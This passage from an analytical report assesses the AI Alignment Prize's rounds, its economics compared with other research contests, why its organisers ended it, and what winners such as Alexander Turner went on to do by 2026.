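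Slepnev did not think more money would help. He wrote that nobody would do good AI safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. One commenter disagreed and thought nobody had yet offered enough money. If prizes together paid enough, and regularly enough, for a productive researcher to live on, the commenter argued, people might plan their careers around them.

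A later contest partly supports the commenter. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, invited proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges considered 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in the first batch and gave $70,000 to eight of them, including $20,000 for one proposal. According to LessWrong's wiki page on the earlier prize, the 2022 contest had 197 entries and 32 winners overall and paid out $274,000.

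These figures come to about $1,400 per entry, less than in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, yet the later contest had almost 20 times as many entries. People seem to have responded to the size of the possible award rather than the average. About 16% of entries won, close to the rate in the Alignment Prize's first round. Larger awards therefore did not obviously bring the flood of bad work that Slepnev had feared, though the two contests' judges may have had different standards. Apart from the money, the field was also bigger by 2022, and an established research group ran the later contest, which was about one carefully described problem.

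Prestige is harder to measure, but it could explain why the decline didn't correct itself. One commenter argued that it should have, because each remaining entrant had a better chance as entries fell, which ought to have attracted people until the number settled above zero. They saw the last two rounds as a reasonable steady state for a prize of that size and thought three or four results were too few to predict further decline. Slepnev answered that people cared more about prestige than money, and that the prestige of winning depends on how many others compete. Fewer entries make the award less impressive, which leads to fewer entries the next time.

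Both effects probably exist. The drop from 12 participants to 10 entries is too small to show whether the contest was settling at a low level or slowly collapsing. A fifth round would have given some indication of which effect was stronger.

### Outsiders and rivals in other contests

Evidence from commercial science gives some support to the organisers' belief that amateurs could contribute. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), by Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani, examined 166 problems that companies' research laboratories had posted on the website InnoCentive, where more than 12,000 scientists took part. Reviewers judged the solutions without knowing who had written them. Solvers were more likely to win the further their expertise was from the problem's field. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani described as outside the inner circle of science, did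 significantly better than men.

Their explanation was that outsiders bring methods specialists haven't considered. But most of these outsiders were trained in another field, so they resemble a chemist working on a biology problem more than a reader who has just discovered AI alignment. The companies had also already found a problem, described it and decided what would count as a solution. Contestants for the AI Alignment Prize had to find their own problem, which is hard without knowing the field.

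Judging also differed. A company can test whether a proposed chemical process works, and an unfamiliar method that passes the test wins. The judges of the AI Alignment Prize had to decide whether an essay had advanced their understanding, and they might easily have mistaken an unfamiliar approach for a confused one. They also knew the names of at least those entrants who submitted in public.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), by Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani, analysed 9,661 software contests and found that additional competitors have two opposite effects. Each person makes less effort because the chance of winning is smaller, but someone is more likely to find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more for problems where it was fairly clear how to proceed. For highly uncertain problems, the contests did better with more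 competitors.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the quality of entries follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten entries will average 1.54 above the mean and the best of 40 will average 2.16 above it, a gain of 0.62. If quality varies three times as much, as it might when nobody knows which approach will work, the gain is about 1.9. Few problems are more uncertain than alignment, so by this reasoning the organisers lost a good deal when entries fell from 40 to 10.

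However, the calculation assumes that the judges can tell which entry is best. Suppose their scores contain random errors that vary as much as quality itself does. The entry they choose will then average 1.53 standard deviations above the mean with 40 entries and 1.09 with ten, so the 30 extra entries add only 0.44. This is the regressional effect from Garrabrant's taxonomy. In the software contests, a test could score the programs, which kept such errors small. In alignment the errors could be large, and each additional entry also took up the judges' time.

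The organisers of the eliciting latent knowledge contest promised to publish summaries of the proposals along with counterexamples, meaning cases in which a proposal would fail. A counterexample gives a losing entrant a specific reason that others can check, though it can't establish that a plan is safe. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize gave some entrants private feedback but published no reasons for rejecting anyone.

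These studies don't settle whether a prize was the right way to spend the money. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* is a literature review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of its authors told a reader that the research was not very clear about when a prize works better than a grant, but that their intuition was that a prize makes sense when suitable candidates are hard to identify. In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) similarly concludes that prizes are useful in safety research when people know the goal but not how to reach it or who will. If the winner is predictable, a funder may as well pay that person in advance.

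By this standard, the AI Alignment Prize was best suited to finding people like Turner and worst suited to paying Garrabrant and Kosoy, whom a funder could easily have identified after the first round. Even for newcomers, it met only half of the condition because it had no agreed target. "Novel ideas about AI alignment" is only a subject, so two competent judges could disagree about whether an entry had achieved anything.

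### Why the organisers stopped

Slepnev proposed ending the prize, and the others agreed. Speaking only for himself, he said his main reason was that he didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause. He saw the choice as cancelling the prize or changing it so that it would grow, and he had no good ideas for changes. In another reply, someone who was apparently one of the three men behind the prize said that it was still a good way to spend money and that the main drawback was the time it took.

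One reader asked why the organisers didn't continue the prize for a while with some of the suggested changes, since they could cancel it later if nobody sent anything worth an award, and would lose little. A doctoral student, apparently William Saunders, was disappointed that it had ended because he had expected to have more to write up later in his studies, and the recognition and a bit of prize money would have helped him finish it. The prize ended after 14 months, so it could do little for people like him, who needed longer to become good enough to win.

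A commenter who was probably Slepnev changed his mind during the discussion. After reading Turner's description of working on whitelisting in his spare time, he wrote that he had got into the field in much the same way. He concluded that money was better spent on bringing people in than on rewarding the best work, and that a competition was therefore the wrong method, because "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes". He suggested a flatter subsidy for studying and mentoring and promised to discuss it with others. The member of the LessWrong team who had never entered similarly suggested smaller prizes for good efforts that didn't succeed.

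Some readers suggested combining a prize with mentoring. One proposed a smaller award for anyone who had given a new researcher substantial help with an entry, but worried that people would add a friend's name. A variation was a flat prize of a few thousand dollars that each person could win only once. Past winners could then earn a somewhat smaller award each time someone they had mentored won, which would give them a reason to recruit people who might later compete with them.

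Others doubted that money could produce more mentors. They thought most people able to mentor were already doing so, and that every additional hour of mentoring would take time from their research. They suggested having one researcher mentor a team instead of an individual, letting beginners help each other, borrowing scientists from other fields to teach general research skills, and writing better introductory material. Another commenter considered AI safety camps, where beginners work on projects together, a significantly more effective use of money than the prize, but gave no figures.

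Mowshowitz promised to write up his own lessons and asked readers to pester him if he hadn't done so within a month. The first reminder came about 12 hours before the month was up. Its writer was puzzled that the three men had engaged so little with people's questions, since finding better ways to fund alignment research should be a high priority if alignment mattered. Later, a reader looked through everything Mowshowitz had posted since January, found no such write-up, and asked whether he had ever published it. Nobody in the thread answered, and the write-up seems never to have appeared.

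## What the winners and other newcomers were doing by 2026

Of the four newcomers who won the prize, only Alexander Turner has a career that is clear up to 2026. Nearly eight years after his first entry, he was still doing alignment research, by then at Google DeepMind. He left the company in mid-2026 over a military contract. His career is weak evidence that the prize turned newcomers into researchers, because he had changed the subject of his doctorate and secured an internship at CHAI before the judges awarded him anything.

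### Where the evidence stops

The organisers reported most winners' positions at the time of the award. The table lists each person's position alongside the latest dated evidence of their work on alignment. "Not traced" means that what the person did later is unknown, and doesn't imply that they left the field.

| Winner | Position at first award | Latest dated evidence of alignment work | Durable researcher |
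|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | Doctoral student with a summer place at CHAI | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes |
| John Maxwell | Unaffiliated | First-round award, January 2018 | Not traced |
| Alex Mennen | Unaffiliated | MIRI internship, August 2018 | Not traced |
| Alex Zhu | Unaffiliated | With MIRI at a workshop for interns, August 2018 | Not traced |
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | *Embedded Agency* as a paper, 2019 | Not traced |
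| Abram Demski | MIRI | *Embedded Agency* as a paper, 2019 | Not traced |
| Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI | *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, 2019 | Not traced |
| Tobias Baumann | FRI | First-round award, January 2018 | Not traced |
| Caspar Oesterheld | FRI | Second-round entries, early 2018 | Not traced |
| Tom Everitt | ANU and DeepMind | Second-round award, April 2018 | Not traced |
| Marcus Hutter | ANU | Second-round award, April 2018 | Not traced |
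| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | Results of the Oracle contest, June 2020 | Not traced |
| Ryan Carey | Not stated | Fourth-round award, January 2019 | Not traced |
| Wei Dai | Unaffiliated, long known in the field | Awards in the Oracle contest, June 2020 | Not traced |

The test for a durable researcher applies five years after a person's first entry or post, so late 2022 at the earliest for people who entered the first round. Apart from Turner's, no date in the table is close to that.

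The newcomers' short-term outcomes look better than their long-term ones. Within months of winning, at least three of the four were at research organisations. By August 2018 Turner was at CHAI, and Mennen and Zhu were with MIRI. But a summer placement is not a career, and Mennen had already attended a summer programme on AI before the prize began.

Some of the salaried winners may also have been recent arrivals. The labels in the results, such as those Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave for the second round, show a winner's employer but not how long they had worked there or how they entered the field. This matters most for Kosoy, Baumann and Oesterheld, and for Carey, who had no label. If all four had entered the field only a year or two earlier, eight of the 14 winners would be recent arrivals instead of four. The contest would then look less like a reward for veterans and more like one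 of several things that happened to people early in their careers. It still wouldn't have brought those four into the field, since anyone with a paid alignment job was already there.

### An internship before an award

Turner was still entering the field when he described how he got started in *Swimming Upstream*, an essay from June 2018. He wrote that by January he had finished the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and was curious about working on AI safety. He didn't plan to start soon. He told himself he would have to study for years before he was worthy of contributing.

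Then he saw an advertisement for summer internships at CHAI. Applicants needed a research proposal and a strong mathematical background, which he doubted he had. He had accepted only weeks before that the problem was serious, and he had not yet read any results in the field. He decided to apply mainly to find out what he should study. He opened "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", chose the problem that interested him most, and thought of whitelisting after about twenty minutes. He assumed that someone had already proposed it or that it was obviously flawed, so he looked for ways it could fail. He also wrote code to test it because he did not trust his own enthusiasm.

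The harder decision was about his doctorate. Turner was in his second year at Oregon State University, with a paid research post in computational chemistry. After a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that taught reasoning and decision-making, CFAR's Anna Salamon asked him why he was working on molecules if he was preparing for technical work on AI safety. He put the question off for a week, then concluded that he wasn't doing what he wanted and wouldn't be for another four years unless he changed something.

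Turner's adviser disagreed with him about the importance of preparing safety measures for more advanced machines, and Turner did not expect support for a change of subject. Leaving the laboratory meant giving up paid work with no promise of funding after the summer. If no other professor would take him, he might have to abandon the degree or borrow tens of thousands of dollars. CHAI accepted him soon after he began considering these risks. He was pleased, but he also worried about being reckless.

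He asked friends on CFAR's staff and his university's confidential advisers how to handle the politics of leaving a laboratory. He also wrote to a mailing list of CFAR workshop alumni, and safety researchers around the world replied, including some at MIRI. He then imagined that a year had passed and the switch had been a terrible mistake, asked himself why, and dealt with the few reasons he came up with. By June he had a new adviser and a summer internship under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who later co-authored his first paper on impact measures. Years later he recalled that he had been ready to face expulsion from his doctoral programme rather than miss that internship.

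In June, Turner credited the Sequences, the workshop and the people who advised him, and did not mention the prize. The organisers announced his first award in July. His story is much closer to the version of Anna's in which she already has a doctoral place with a supervisor in the field. He had accepted the risk of debt and of losing his degree before he had any reason to expect $2,500, let alone $10,000.

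The prize could still have affected Turner, despite this order of events. He knew about it early. In the discussion under the first round's results, where cousin_it invited entries to the second, Turner left a one-line comment that he would "just email about this", and later withdrew it. He may have been asking a question or sending an entry that lost. Seeing the organisers pay people with no affiliation may have encouraged him, as it encouraged SilentCal. The money also came when he had no research funding in term time. These are reasons to think the prize made an existing plan easier to carry out, but they give little reason to think he would have gone back to working on molecules without it.

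His case also shows how several programmes can claim credit for the same person. CHAI reported the 2019 award under a headline saying that a former intern had won. CFAR could cite the workshop and the conversation in the car, LessWrong the criticism he received from Demski, Oregon State his doctorate, and the prize's organisers his two awards. If all five published lists of the newcomers they had helped become researchers, adding up the lists would count him five times.

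### From intern to mentor

Turner interned at CHAI for several summers, finished his doctorate in 2022 and returned to CHAI as a postdoc. He then joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist. In April 2026, seven years and ten months after he entered the third round, his LessWrong profile still listed him on DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team.

Turner's career outlasted attainable utility preservation, the idea that won most of the money. By the end of his doctorate he thought it was pointless for aligning very advanced AI, though he was still delighted that one randomly chosen goal could make an agent cautious in SafeLife. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He put the delay down partly to comfort, because a problem with clear boundaries let him keep proving theorems without asking how they fitted into the larger problem.

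He also blamed the way he had treated readers' reactions. As a beginner with no credentials, he had decided to earn respect first, because he thought other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste. He kept up the habit, worrying about upvotes and about a commenter finding a single careless step that would invalidate a whole post. When someone with a high reputation wrote something confusing, he assumed that he was misreading it. Public criticism had improved his first entries and helped him write arguments he could defend. By his own account, it also made him slower to pursue ideas that weren't ready for that scrutiny, a drawback that no results post could have shown.

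Turner later trained newcomers himself through MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. His MATS page, *Alex Turner*, lists work from three cohorts. One paper studied maze-solving agents and introduced steering vectors, which MATS calls a "now-staple" technique. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction without retraining it. Turner's later groups applied the method to the language models GPT-2-XL and Llama-2.

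The technique has little to do with the work that won the prize, so judging the prize by the later use of impact measures would leave it out. Counting Turner as one researcher who stayed in the field would also leave out anyone who stayed because he had mentored them. However, MATS presents these projects as highlights, so they can't show how many of his students went on to careers in alignment. The prize was also only a small part of what led to the projects.

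### Leaving DeepMind

In early 2026 Turner put much of his effort into a dispute about how governments could use Google's models. His account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), begins in January, when he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the Department of Homeland Security whose officers had killed two people. He set out to persuade the company to stop. Within weeks he broadened his aim, because the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use of their systems. Turner objected that the law, written before modern AI, left room for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

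He worked out who could decide the matter and asked them directly, much as he had when changing adviser. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned but might listen to a handful of people it could not replace. He and his friends gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two from colleagues at DeepMind and Google's research division for a petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and methods of oversight and sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff.

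Turner also sought help from people he knew from his years in alignment. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked Stuart Russell, whose centre had taken him on as an intern, to speak up for Anthropic, a rival company refusing to drop its limits on weapons and surveillance. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to try if he had time and called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" on stage, but no written statement followed.

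Google signed the Pentagon deal. On 4 May, Fortune (2026) quoted Turner, then still a research scientist at DeepMind, as saying that he had spent the previous two months trying to prevent it. He had resigned by mid-July, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor. The OECD's summary is labelled as AI-generated, but it agrees with Turner's own account of why he left. This report does not trace what he did next.

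A survey of winners' employers in autumn 2026 might have counted him as having left the field. The five-year test avoids that mistake because he passed it in 2023, but it measures only whether a person stayed. It counts someone whose papers nobody reads the same as someone whose work other researchers build on, and it doesn't separate people who left on principle from those who left for lack of ability or money.

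By then Turner also no longer used LessWrong much, according to his profile on the site, where he had started. Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, describes him as one of its highest-karma users before he quit. He still published his account of leaving DeepMind on the Alignment Forum, where a moderator hesitated before giving it full prominence because part of its purpose was social.

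In comments on a dispute over how a senior researcher had treated colleagues, Turner wrote that speaking out could lose people funding, invitations and jobs in a field where everyone knew everyone. He thought junior researchers might also fear that moderators would hold it against work they later wanted to share on the Forum. He had talked to about ten people with experiences of their own, but he was a party to the dispute and cited no case of moderators doing this. Still, the field's small size, which had let an unknown student get a detailed reply from a MIRI researcher in 2018, also made it risky to fall out with anyone.

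### Entrants who lost

A fair test of the prize would compare its winners with similar people who entered and lost. The threads show only who entered again in later rounds, so they support only a short-term comparison.

Berick Cook and Roland Pihlakas both entered again after losing. Cook lost in the first round and entered the second with a new piece, *Anatomy of Prediction and Predictive AI*, hoping he was early enough this time to get comments before the deadline. Pihlakas spent a couple of months expanding a two-page article on self-deception for the second round. He entered the third with a plan for interactive simulations that would show the public how AI systems fail, and with two proposals for slowing the race to build AI. One proposal was to tax the use of robots as heavily as human labour.

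David Manheim had been thinking about a paper on adversarial Goodhart for a couple of years. He hoped to finish it for the second round but missed the deadline, so he submitted other work and said he would try again for the third. Johannes Treutlein already had a collaborator in the field, having written one of his four entries with Caspar Oesterheld, a first-round winner. Both look more like people who were already entering the field, or already in it, than beginners attracted by the contest. Charlie Steiner doesn't belong in the comparison because he never had an entry ready.

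This report does not cover the later careers of Cook, Pihlakas, Manheim and Treutlein, or of Eric Langlois and William Saunders, who won money in Christiano's *Prize for probable problems*. Saunders was still active in 2019, when he entered the Oracle contest, and he shared one of the awards that Armstrong announced in June 2020.

Some losing entrants would be hard to trace. About a dozen people submitted second-round entries in the public thread, several under only a screen name, such as X4vier or Taroth. Another user, Patterns_Everywhere, who dabbled in theories of general AI, asked the organisers for criticism, got it by email, and thanked them for a better understanding of how people criticise ideas. Nobody could tell from the thread whether that person now works in alignment under a real name, and a count of researchers would miss what they had learned about the subject if they went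 back to another job.

### The trouble with familiar names

John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes never won the prize and became known by posting. In its newsletter, MIRI recommended Wentworth's work from the 2019 writing day. But the two would make a poor comparison group, because they come to mind for having become well known, which is the outcome the comparison is supposed to measure. This report does not trace their first grants or current positions, but complete biographies would not help much with the main question.

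The error can be large. Suppose 100 newcomers begin posting in the same year and ten of them become long-term researchers. Years later, someone tries to trace the group from memory and names that still appear on the Forum. They recognise nine of the ten who stayed and six of the 90 who left. Nine of the 15 people on their list are still in the field, so they calculate a success rate of 60%, when the true rate is 10%.

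The same thing happens on a smaller scale among the prize's winners. Turner is easy to trace because he has a public profile, a mentor's page and an interview, and the press covered his resignation. A winner who took a software job in 2019 would have left no such trail, and neither would one who does alignment work at a company without publishing. The winners who can't be traced may therefore include successes as well as failures. But well-known researchers are still the easiest to find, so a list built from whoever is visible will be too optimistic at first.

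### How many newcomers lasted

The four rounds received roughly 100 entries (about 40, 37, 12 and 10), counting each of the third round's participants as one entry.

For every 100 entries, the winners included between 1 and 4 newcomers who stayed. The low figure counts only Turner, and the high figure assumes that Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu stayed too. The evidence doesn't favour either end of the range.

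Newcomers who never won could add to it, but both their number and the share who lasted are unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that the 100 entries came from 60 people, because many entered more than once, and that three-quarters of those people were newcomers. That would make 45 newcomers, 41 of whom never won. The table shows the results if different shares of those 41 lasted.

| Assumption | Durable newcomers | Per 100 entries | Share of 45 newcomers |
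|---|---|---|---|
| Only Turner lasted | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| All four newcomers who won lasted, and none who lost | 4 | 4 | 9% |
| All four, and 1 in 20 of those who lost | about 6 | 6 | 13% |
| All four, and 1 in 10 of those who lost | about 8 | 8 | 18% |

A cautious range is therefore 1 to 4 durable newcomers per 100 entries counting only the winners, and perhaps up to 8 counting the losers too. The last two rows are guesses about people nobody has counted, so they deserve less weight than the first.

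These figures count everyone who entered the field and stayed, whatever the reason, so fewer people came because of the prize. Turner had arrived before his first award, so no winner is confirmed to have entered because of it. The number could be as high as three, but only if Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu all stayed and would all have gone elsewhere without the prize, which is unlikely for Mennen, who had already attended the summer programme. An unknown entrant who lost could raise the total. SilentCal, for one, said the prize had moved him to start.

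The cost per durable newcomer is just as uncertain. The organisers paid out $60,000, so it was $60,000 if Turner was the only one and $15,000 if there were four. Both figures include the whole budget, although three-quarters of it went to established people for work that other researchers used.

Nuño Sempere followed up on another route from the same years, grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports people working on risks to humanity's future, including those from AI. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* won third place and $975 in CEA's last prize for posts on the EA Forum, which covered May to July 2021. A fund can list everyone it has paid, including people who, like Steiner with his reading, ended up with nothing to submit and whom the AI Alignment Prize could not have listed.

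The two groups' success rates need to be compared with care. Sempere wrote two to three years after the grants, so a grantee who looked settled in 2021 might have left before the five-year mark. The fund also chose its grantees from a larger number of applicants, so its success rate should be compared with that of the prize's winners (of the four newcomers who won, between one and four lasted) rather than with the rate per entry, which includes everyone the judges turned down.
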